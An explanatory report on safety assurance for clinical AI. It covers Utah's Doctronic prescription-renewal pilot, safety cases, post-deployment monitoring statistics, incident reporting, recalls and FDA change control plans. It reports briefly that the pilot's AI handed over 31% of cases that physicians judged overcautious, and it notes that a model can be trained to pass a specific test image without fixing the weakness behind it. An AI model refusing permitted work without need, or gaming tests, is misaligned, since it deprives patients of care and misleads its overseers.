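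It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in the second stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of them, but the agreement requires a physician to review them all.

### The doctors' objections and the replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and on 20 April it recommended suspending it immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without it, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

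The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the design before launch, and that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician checked every renewal. That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board's objection is strongest in the third, when the patient depends on the program's questions, whether it escalates, and checks of a small random sample. The state can cancel the pilot at any time, but that safeguard depends on someone noticing a problem.

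The members present at the Utah Medical Board's May meeting unanimously ratified the letter (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026) and asked for a joint meeting with the AI office. The board and the office have since formed a working group.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a patient is injured. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first faced. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In the memorandum, the Office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state has also agreed not to discipline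 a physician merely for being the named prescriber, so renewals may eventually be issued under the name of a doctor who has not seen them.

Utah can't waive federal law, and the FDA may regard the program as a medical device. Doctronic considers it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

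The company's best argument is that the present system also harms people. Matt Pavelle, its co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. The Office uses the same number more cautiously, as deaths "associated" with missed medication. Neither figure measures how many deaths a chatbot could prevent by renewing prescriptions, but someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting weeks for an appointment is plainly at risk. Pavelle also called the first drug list very conservative.

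### The first five months

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. The published results cover five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They judged 69% of the hand-overs appropriate and 31% too cautious. So out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that the first reviewer wouldn't approve without more information, and handed over about nine that it could have renewed.

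A second physician then reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and the agreement rate rose to 97%, counting a case as agreed if either physician approved it. This method can only raise the rate, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, makes a fairer comparison and reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

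The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a symptom and the AI didn't ask, the physician couldn't know about it. The results also don't show whether the reviewers would have caught a bad recommendation, since agreement is high both when the AI is right and when reviewers are inattentive. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could test this by planting errors in some cases.

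About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. These findings are reassuring about the first stage, in which a physician approved everything, but they are little evidence about the other stages. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had postponed most measurements of it.

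*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that by early October the state had approved three more pilots, including Nolla's, that could eventually run without human review. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its list, and Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now hands over. Responding to the finding of overcaution, the Office said it isn't "rushing to see that happen". If Doctronic makes the program less cautious, the agreement rates from the first stage will no longer describe it, and the count of 250 patients should start again.

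## Safety cases, the argument that a system is safe enough

A hospital that has followed the steps so far has a risk file, test results, a list of forbidden orders and a plan for switching the sepsis program off. Somebody still has to decide whether the program is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

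Safety cases are much older than modern AI and have mostly spread after disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators were moving from detailed rules to goals, leaving the company, which usually knows its equipment best, to show how it meets them. This approach suits AI because its methods change faster than anyone can write rules for them.

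### A small safety case for the sepsis alert

A safety case starts from a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence, such as a test result or a log, supports the claim, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough. The context specifies what the claim covers, including the software version and the wards where it is used. An assumption is something the case relies on without proving it. Engineers often diagram these parts in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

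Suppose the hospital has run a silent trial of the alert in which 240 patients developed sepsis. A small case might read:

- Top claim: the alert is acceptably safe for adults on the general wards, meaning that late recognition of sepsis seriously harms no more than four of them a year.
- Context: the current version of the program, about 240 cases a year, and nurses' rounds as often as now.
- Assumption: one in eight patients missed by both the program and the nurses suffers serious harm.
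- Sub-claim 1: the program flags 80% of cases in time. Evidence: it flagged 192 of the 240 in the trial.
- Sub-claim 2: a nurse receives each alert within five minutes and examines the patient. Evidence: a log of test alerts and timed drills, both including nights.
- Sub-claim 3: nurses on their rounds recognise half of the cases the program misses. Evidence: clinicians who read the charts found that nurses had recognised 24 of the 48 missed cases.

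Together with the assumption, these figures give three patients seriously harmed a year, which matches the earlier risk estimate and is below the limit of four. A full safety case would need more branches, including one for false alarms.

This case would fail if nurses came to rely on the alerts. During the silent trial they couldn't see the scores, so they were watching every patient for sepsis. Once the alerts are on, they may recognise only a quarter of the cases the system misses. The number of patients seriously harmed would then rise to 4.5 a year, the same as if the hospital cut the rounds, and the top claim would be false even though all the evidence is accurate.

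A completed checklist would hide this problem, because a reviewer could truthfully tick that the trial took place, that test alerts arrive and that the rounds continue. In a safety case, the author must explain why a result from a ward without alerts should hold on a ward with them, and a reader can challenge that explanation.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component, meaning a trained model together with the hardware and software that run it. The University of York published the method in February 2021. It mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. At the end of each of its six stages, the developers fill in a template for one part of the argument.

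| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the developers argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The whole system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its setting and the component | The component's share of the safety requirements | The component meets its share in the stated setting |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of an expert review or simulation | The measurable version keeps the intent of the original, and the model satisfies it |
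| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements with reasons; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are good enough to build and test the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The type of model, its settings and the training process are suitable, and it passes the internal tests |
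| 5. Verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Test results or proofs; a log of how testers kept their data separate | The model meets each requirement on inputs the developers never saw |
| 6. Deployment | The model; the system's requirements and descriptions; realistic scenarios | A log of expected errors; results from testing the integrated system | The system stays safe when the model errs, and goes on doing so in use |

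The first stage assumes that the requirements assigned to the component are correct. If the hospital forgot to require that someone receive the alerts, the developers could complete all six stages without noticing, because only a safety case for the whole system can reveal that omission.

The second stage is hard because a model's output doesn't measure danger, so developers must translate each safety requirement into limits on that output. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must recognise pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The model draws boxes on camera images, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian. The developers have to justify both this translation and the 10% figure. Every model also needs robustness requirements.

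The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is rarely possible. A program that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction would need data for 16,856 combinations. The team may have no data for some of them, but it has to identify those gaps and explain why they don't make the system unsafe. The training data for a DeepMind model that predicted kidney failure was unbalanced, because 93.6% of the patients were men.

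Testers collect verification data to break the model, and they hide it from the developers because a developer who saw a failing image could train the model to pass on that image without fixing the general weakness. Testers may also use mathematical proof, but a proof can be exact and still not very useful. For example, proving that a network gives the same answer for one image whenever its pixel values change by less than 0.06 doesn't show how well the network works in the rain.

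AMLAS produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a 2022 worked example for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports 34 separate pieces of evidence for the machine-learning component alone.

### Whole systems, ethics and general-purpose models

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out York's method for whole systems. The July 2026 revision mainly changed the verification stage. The method divides the top claim in two: the system is safe in the conditions its designers defined, and it stays safe outside them. To support the second claim, developers have to show that the system detects when it is leaving those conditions, makes the transition safely and has a low-risk way to operate outside them. For the version of the sepsis program that orders antibiotics, they would have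 to show what happens when a 15-year-old is placed on an adult ward.

SACE also marks where a claim needs a further argument about confidence. For example, a claim that the designers have dealt with every hazard needs an argument that their list of hazards is complete. But SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and it covers only work done before deployment.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), another York template, organises the argument around justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for human autonomy, with transparency in support. Its example is an imaginary robotaxi service, but a hospital might want such an argument too. If the sepsis alert missed far more cases in one ethnic group than in another, an argument about justice would fail, even though the small case above would still pass as long as total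 harm stayed below four patients a year.

The BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", combines these pieces. An ethics argument and a system safety argument sit above the argument for the model, which follows AMLAS if developers trained the model for one purpose. For a general-purpose model, the evidence comes from evaluations, outside audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Habli and colleagues observe that recent work on safety cases for the most capable models focuses on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than on a particular use. They want that work connected to the system and the people around it. This matters to a hospital because evidence that a language model won't help a terrorist doesn't show that the antibiotic doses it recommends are safe.

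### What a safety case did for the AI Clinician

Researchers at York and Imperial College London applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the model learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, and for every four-hour period it assigns a patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses. Its training gave a reward if the patient survived for 90 days and a penalty if the patient died, so a reckless dose was not penalized if the patient lived.

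Expert clinicians helped define four hazards, two involving too little treatment and two involving too much. The researchers then counted how often doctors had made each of these choices when the situation arose.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
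| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Even before any changes, the model made the hazardous choice less often than doctors in three of the situations, with no significant difference in the one with signs of too little fluid. The researchers then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty, set by trial and error, for every choice that matched a hazard.

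Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made. The original model accounts for more than half of that reduction, and the penalty used in retraining accounts for the remaining 1,150.

The retrained model still recommended a hazardous choice nearly 19,000 times, because a penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it. A hard limit could block every maximum vasopressor dose for patients with high blood pressure, but a few patients, such as some with bleeding around the brain, need their pressure kept high. A limit on orders cannot prevent the hazards of too little treatment, which arise when nobody orders the treatment a patient needs.

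The study leaves most of the safety case unproved. The researchers counted hazardous choices in the training data, using the same four definitions they had used to set the penalty. The drop in hazardous choices shows that the model learned to avoid what it was penalised for, but not that it would do as well with new patients, which AMLAS's verification stage is meant to test. The researchers also did not assess whether patients would have done better, and they left AMLAS's data management and field testing for other work.

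The comparison with doctors may also make the model look better than it is. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less ill, so their doctors may have judged that they could tolerate it. Others were probably near the end of life, despite efforts to exclude such patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their approach necessary but not sufficient. The study's main contribution is to show that developers can measure a hazard described by clinicians and then change a model to reduce it.

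### Where the rules ask for one

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical-safety standards. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Both date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018. Under NHS England's supplier requirements, *Clinical Safety*, a company shows that it meets DCB0129 with a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. It must also appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS guidance on digital regulations, a hospital can ask for the company's report but must still make its own assessment. This makes sense for the sepsis alert, because the company doesn't know how often the nurses do their rounds.

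NHS England calls DCB0129 and DCB0160 mandatory, but for now the law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two legal changes. Since 7 July 2025, such standards have been able to impose a duty to comply, and since 5 February 2026 that duty can extend to software suppliers. The 2018 versions don't use these powers, but future revisions probably will.

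NHS England announced a review of both standards in December 2024, partly because of AI (*NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, Digital Health, 2024). NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 and a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and all named AI among the gaps. They also found the compliance checks too weak, so a hospital may never be told that its safety case is poor.

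American regulators have asked for safety cases more selectively. The FDA requested them from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, as *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for products that operate without human supervision, mainly vehicles. It lists the topics a safety case must address, from sensors to maintenance, but leaves the design to the manufacturer. Its scope statement, as listed by GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The standard first appeared in 2020, and the latest edition GlobalSpec lists is the third, from March 2023. That edition added examples for self-driving trucks and provides for both self-assessment and independent assessment (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition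 of UL 4600*). The sepsis alert is outside the standard's scope because a nurse acts on every warning.

The largest recent change also concerns vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which are based on a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, 2026, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*). The management system must pass an audit (UN News, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Rules like these can therefore let a dangerous vehicle onto the road if its safety case is weak.

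### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a very hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers".

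Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, later described what went wrong in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or serviced Nimrods at their home base helped to write it, and few there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that killed the crew. The compartment where the fire started had fuel close to intense heat and no fire-suppression system, and the case did not address this.

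He thought long documents were part of the problem. Military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and he had seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long. A reader can easily miss one unsatisfactory box among hundreds.

A deeper objection is that the author of a safety case sets out to prove the system safe and so looks for evidence that it is. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Specialists in advanced AI disagree about how serious this bias is. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that sceptics fear motivated reasoning and false assurance, while supporters expect that writing a case will make researchers examine assumptions and rare failures that ordinary tests miss. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends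 on whether the author stands to profit from the system.

No one can calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves, either. In the sepsis safety case, the system flagged 192 of 240 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 75% to 85%. Nurses recognised 24 of the 48 cases it missed, which gives an interval of 36% to 64%. If the true sensitivity is 75% and nurses recognise half of the missed cases, the expected number of patients seriously harmed is 3.75 a year. If sensitivity is 80% but nurses recognise only 36% of the missed cases, it is 3.84, also below the limit of four. If both rates are at the bottom of their ranges, the expected number is 4.8 and the top claim fails.

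A statistician could estimate the probability of that combination. But the trial gives no probability that nurses will stop looking once the alerts are on, or that the argument is missing a whole branch. Researchers have proposed formulas for combining such doubts into one figure. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed these formulas in *Safety Science* and showed that the formulas can produce implausible results.

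Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, without robust evidence that they are effective. This is a good reason to keep safety cases short, but a weaker reason to do without them, because the hospital has to decide about the sepsis alert anyway and unwritten reasoning is harder to challenge.

### Looking for what would defeat the case

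Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He recommended that they be short and easy to understand, and that the people who use and maintain the equipment have a major part in writing them. For the sepsis alert, those people are the ward nurses, who would know which workstation is unattended at night.

Independent review is the usual answer to bias, but the reviewer has to test whether the safety case's claims are true. Auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether the right process had been followed. A reviewer of the sepsis case would learn more by choosing one sub-claim and checking it on a ward at three in the morning. The reviewer also needs the authority to delay the launch.

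A more direct remedy is to make the author search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might fail. In 2013 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed building the whole argument this way, so that confidence grows as engineers eliminate defeaters. A defeater may cast doubt on the claim itself, as when last month's log shows an alert that took 20 minutes to arrive, or on the evidence, as when the clinicians who read the charts could see the program's scores. It may also be a reason that sound evidence doesn't support the claim, as with the silent trial, which measured nurses before they had alerts to rely on.

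They suggested recording confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. This count doesn't measure how serious the remaining doubts are. The Nimrod safety case might have looked respectable on that measure, with 60% of its risks closed, but the fatal risk was among the other 40%. A reviewer should therefore consider what harm a patient could suffer if each remaining doubt proved justified, before counting the doubts.

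The safety case also has to change once the system is in use. For each assumption, the author can name someone to monitor it and a result that would reopen the decision. If the sepsis program still flags 80% of cases, more than four patients a year would be seriously harmed if nurses recognised fewer than a third of the cases it misses. The hospital could use that one-third rate as its trigger, but it would have only about 48 missed cases a year to measure. If nurses recognised half of them, the confidence interval would again start at 36%, barely above the trigger. The hospital therefore also needs a quicker warning, such as a weekly count of the rounds that nurses skipped.

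## Monitoring, incident reports and updates after deployment

A trigger in a safety case is useful only if someone collects the figures and has the authority to act on them. Joyce and colleagues recommend arranging both before launch. They say the team installing a tool should set thresholds for errors and declining performance, plan how staff will work if the tool has to go offline, and name the people who will review the results, handle new versions and make the final decision on safety.

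### What to measure and who acts

For the sepsis alert, the monitoring plan could fit on one page:

| Measure | How often | Threshold for action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a current score | Daily | More than 10% | Technician responsible for the program |
| Test alerts that reach a nurse within five minutes | Daily, including nights | Fewer than 95% over a week | The same technician |
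| Alerts per 100 patients | Weekly | Outside the range seen in the silent trial | Doctor responsible for the program |
| Nurses' rounds skipped | Weekly | More than before the program arrived | Head nurse |
| Sepsis cases missed | Monthly | A statistical limit, worked out below | The doctor, who reports to the governance team |

Counting alerts takes little effort and can reveal some faults quickly. If a new analyser starts reporting lactate in a different unit, the number of alerts will probably jump the same day. But the count could stay steady even if the program lost true alerts and gained the same number of false ones, so someone also has to check the diagnoses. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests a similar combination for imaging software, with automatic warnings when the data change and periodic review by radiologists.

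### How far performance can fall before anyone notices

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time as patients, equipment or practice change. The difficulty is telling drift from bad luck. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year sees about 40 cases of sepsis a month. If the program's sensitivity is still 80%, it should detect 32 of them on average, with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.5

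A month with 29 detections is therefore unremarkable. Engineers usually set the alarm three standard deviations from the expected value, which here means 24 detections or fewer. A program that is still working properly would set off this alarm about once in 28 years.

If sensitivity falls to 60%, the program will detect 24 cases in an average month, and the alarm will sound in roughly half of months. A smaller fall is much harder to spot. At a sensitivity of 70%, the alarm sounds in only 12% of months, so the hospital would wait almost nine months on average. In that time, the program would miss about 35 more patients than it should. An alarm set at two standard deviations would sound sooner but would also produce more false alarms:

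| Alarm sounds at | False alarms at 80% sensitivity | Chance per month at 70% | Chance per month at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 detections or fewer | Once in 28 years | 12% | 56% |
| 26 detections or fewer | Once in 4 years | 30% | 79% |

A better method is to let small shortfalls add up. At 80% sensitivity the program misses 8 cases a month, and at 70% it misses 12, so the hospital can take 10 as the dividing line. Each month an analyst adds the number of missed cases to a running total and subtracts 10, without letting the total fall below zero:

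new total = max(0, old total + missed cases − 10)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches 8. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Here it gives about as few false alarms as the three-deviation rule but detects a fall to 70% in between four and five months instead of nine. The two methods detect a fall to 60% about equally quickly. The hospital's only extra work is keeping the total.

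A very small hospital has too few cases to monitor sensitivity reliably, whatever formula it uses. With four cases a month, the three-deviation alarm would sound only if the program missed all four. Even at 60% sensitivity, that would happen about once in three years. As with testing before use, such a hospital has to pool its cases with other hospitals or rely on the vendor, though it can still run the daily checks itself.

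### Late diagnoses and illnesses that never develop

These calculations assume that the hospital knows at the end of each month who had sepsis. But clerks may assign diagnosis codes only after a patient goes home, and clinicians may take weeks to review the charts. Suppose that by the end of the month the hospital has confirmed 30 of the 40 cases, and the program had flagged 27 of them. Its sensitivity appears to be 90%. If the program had flagged only five of the ten cases confirmed later, its true sensitivity is 80%. Early figures can easily be too high, because obvious symptoms make sepsis easier for both doctors and programs to detect. An analyst should therefore compare February's cases with January's only when both months' records are equally complete.

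Treatment causes a more awkward problem, because successful treatment can make the program look less sensitive than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition requires signs of organ damage, which prompt antibiotics may prevent. Suppose the program flags 32 of 40 patients who are developing sepsis, and early treatment stops eight of them from ever meeting the definition. The records show 32 cases, of which the program flagged 24. Sensitivity appears to have fallen from 80% to 75%, and the eight patients whom the alert helped most count as false alarms. An analyst who kept the alarm limit at 24 detections would sound the alarm because the program and the nurses had done their jobs well. Recalculating the limit from the number of recorded cases would prevent that mistake, but the measured sensitivity would still be lower than the true figure.

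The error can also go the other way, since an alert may prompt the blood cultures and antibiotics that make a case count as sepsis. The best remedy is for clinicians to review a sample of charts each month, without seeing the scores, and judge whether each patient was developing sepsis. They can't be certain what would have happened without treatment, but they can at least recognise a patient whose infection was treated in time.

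When an alarm goes off, the hospital should investigate rather than automatically switch the program off. The technician would first check whether the data are arriving correctly, and the doctor would then check whether the patients or the diagnostic coding have changed. A program with 60% sensitivity still finds 24 patients a month, so the hospital could keep the alerts running while it restores full rounds. It could also tell the nurses that the program is missing more cases than usual.

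### Why harm from AI escapes existing reports

Monitoring finds patterns, while incident reports describe individual events, including near misses. Joyce and colleagues give several reasons why hospitals' existing reporting systems tend to overlook AI. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but most never see the software. Staff may not know that a tool uses AI, or may blame a colleague for an error that began with the software. When software makes the same error consistently, nobody may recognise it as one. Frequent updates can also change the risks without users realising.

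A death after a missed alert looks like any other death from sepsis, so the incident report will probably describe late antibiotics and may name the nurse on duty.

Joyce and colleagues conclude that there are "no widely adopted organizational practices and procedures" for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. They base this judgement on a workshop in September 2025 and conversations with hospital leaders, developers and regulators. They didn't survey hospitals, so the finding doesn't show how many have good procedures of their own.

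Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When a report is flagged, a clinician and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review, together with the people responsible for the tool. The reviewers record the cause and severity of each incident, even if someone prevented the harm. Complaints that aren't safety incidents, such as a tool fitting badly into the ward's routine, go on a separate list, and dashboards show trends for each tool and location.

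This is a sensible design because it adds almost no work for the person reporting. Joyce and colleagues give no figures on whether it finds more incidents. The design depends on somebody suspecting that AI played a part, which is least likely when an alert fails to appear. A hospital could look for missed alerts by checking the program's log after every death from sepsis, whether or not the report mentions software.

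### Where reports go and what they miss

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI proposed voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety events. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, a hospital would record unsafe recommendations, biased outputs, near misses and sharp drops in performance after an update. It would send the details, without identifying anyone, to an independent body such as a Patient Safety Organization. These organisations collect confidential reports from healthcare providers, and federal law generally keeps the reports out of lawsuits.

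Confidentiality should encourage hospitals to report faults frankly, and other hospitals could then learn about a fault before it reached their patients. But a voluntary scheme can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many hospitals noticed it and didn't report it. Blinding can also remove details that other hospitals need. If a sepsis program fails only with one make of laboratory analyser, a useful report has to name the program, its version and the analyser, even if it leaves out the hospital.

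The FDA collects reports of adverse events involving medical devices in a database long known as MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, along with malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The database can't provide failure rates because it doesn't record how often people use each device. It also leaves out any sepsis alert that the law doesn't count as a device.

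Reports on AI devices often lack the detail needed to explain what happened. Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 of them for a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 cases, but 148 reports contained too little information to tell. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing in the same journal in 2025, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and found that fewer than five products accounted for nearly all of them. The other products may have had few reports because they were safe, or because their users did not recognise the errors.

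The AI Incident Database covers every sector and takes most of its cases from news stories. Anyone can search it, so engineers can use it to find kinds of failure they hadn't considered. But it is likely to miss failures that journalists don't report, such as a sepsis program that gradually becomes less accurate in a small hospital.

All of these systems rely on someone suspecting that the software is at fault. The American College of Radiology's registry relies less on this, because participating organisations automatically send it data on how certain imaging tools perform. The college combines the results and reports back, so a hospital can learn that a tool performs worse there than elsewhere. A similar registry for sepsis alerts would help small hospitals that can't measure sensitivity on their own, but the hospitals would all have to define sepsis the same way.

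### What recalls show

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a device may have to recall it, which can mean correcting the software while the device stays in use. In probably the best recent study, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without clinical trials.

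The early recalls are a good reason to watch a new product closely in its first year, but they are weaker evidence that AI devices fail unusually early. Many of the 950 devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can only have had an early recall. The study also doesn't show that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units and have more staff looking for faults.

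A recall of an AI device may also concern a cable or an ordinary software bug. The 94% of devices without a recall may include some with faults nobody has found, so a low recall rate is poor evidence that a sepsis alert still works.

### What a vendor may change without asking again

Developers usually correct drift by updating the model, but updates can introduce new risks. US law generally requires the maker of a medical device to get a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated reviews, the maker can describe future updates in a change control plan when it first applies to sell the product. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product, and the maker may then carry out those updates without another application if it follows the plan exactly.

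The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain. The agency reissued the final guidance in August 2025 (FDA guidance page). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the plan's three parts.

The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes and how often the maker expects to make them. It must state whether software or a person will install each change, and whether every customer will get the same change. If each hospital retrains a sepsis program on its own records, for example, the plan must explain which local conditions justify a local change.

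The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker has to keep the test data away from the people developing the model and set the pass mark in advance. If an update fails its test because of something in the plan, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The protocol also covers what to tell users, how to monitor the new version and, where appropriate, when to go back to the old one.

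The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, including bias, of each change and then of all the changes together. Two updates that are harmless separately may cause harm together. For example, one update might raise the alert threshold for older patients to reduce false alarms, while another stops using a laboratory result that helped identify sepsis in the same patients.

### One permitted update and one forbidden one

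One of the FDA's examples, similar to the sepsis alert, is a program that detects when patients are becoming unstable. Under its plan, the maker may retrain it to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original.

Suppose the sepsis vendor has a similar plan. The original sensitivity is 80%, and the plan requires the 95% confidence interval for the new version's sensitivity to lie entirely above 75%. The vendor retrains the model on newer records and tests it on 1,000 sepsis cases that the developers have never seen. The new version flags 790 of them, a sensitivity of 79%, and raises a fifth fewer false alarms. The confidence interval runs from 76.5% to 81.5%, so the vendor may release the new version, update the instructions and tell its customers. If the vendor had flagged 158 of only 200 cases, the sensitivity would still be 79%, but the interval would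 start at about 73% and the update would fail.

The guidance calls for comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. If a model were compared only with its previous version, it could lose five percentage points of sensitivity at every update and still pass each time. After four updates, its sensitivity would have fallen from 80% to 60%.

Now suppose the retrained model can also predict sepsis six hours before it develops, and the vendor wants to advertise this. The plan doesn't cover this use, however good the results are, because it contains no method for testing predictions about people who aren't yet ill. Doctors might also start giving antibiotics to patients with no signs of infection. The vendor therefore needs a new FDA review. The FDA treats the same discovery this way in its patient-monitoring example.

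A vendor can also break the rules by making a type of update that the plan allows but not following the plan's methods. Suppose the plan requires three clinicians to decide which test patients had sepsis, and the vendor saves time by using billing codes instead. The plan then doesn't cover the update, even if the update improves the program. Selling the device after departing from the plan can violate federal law.

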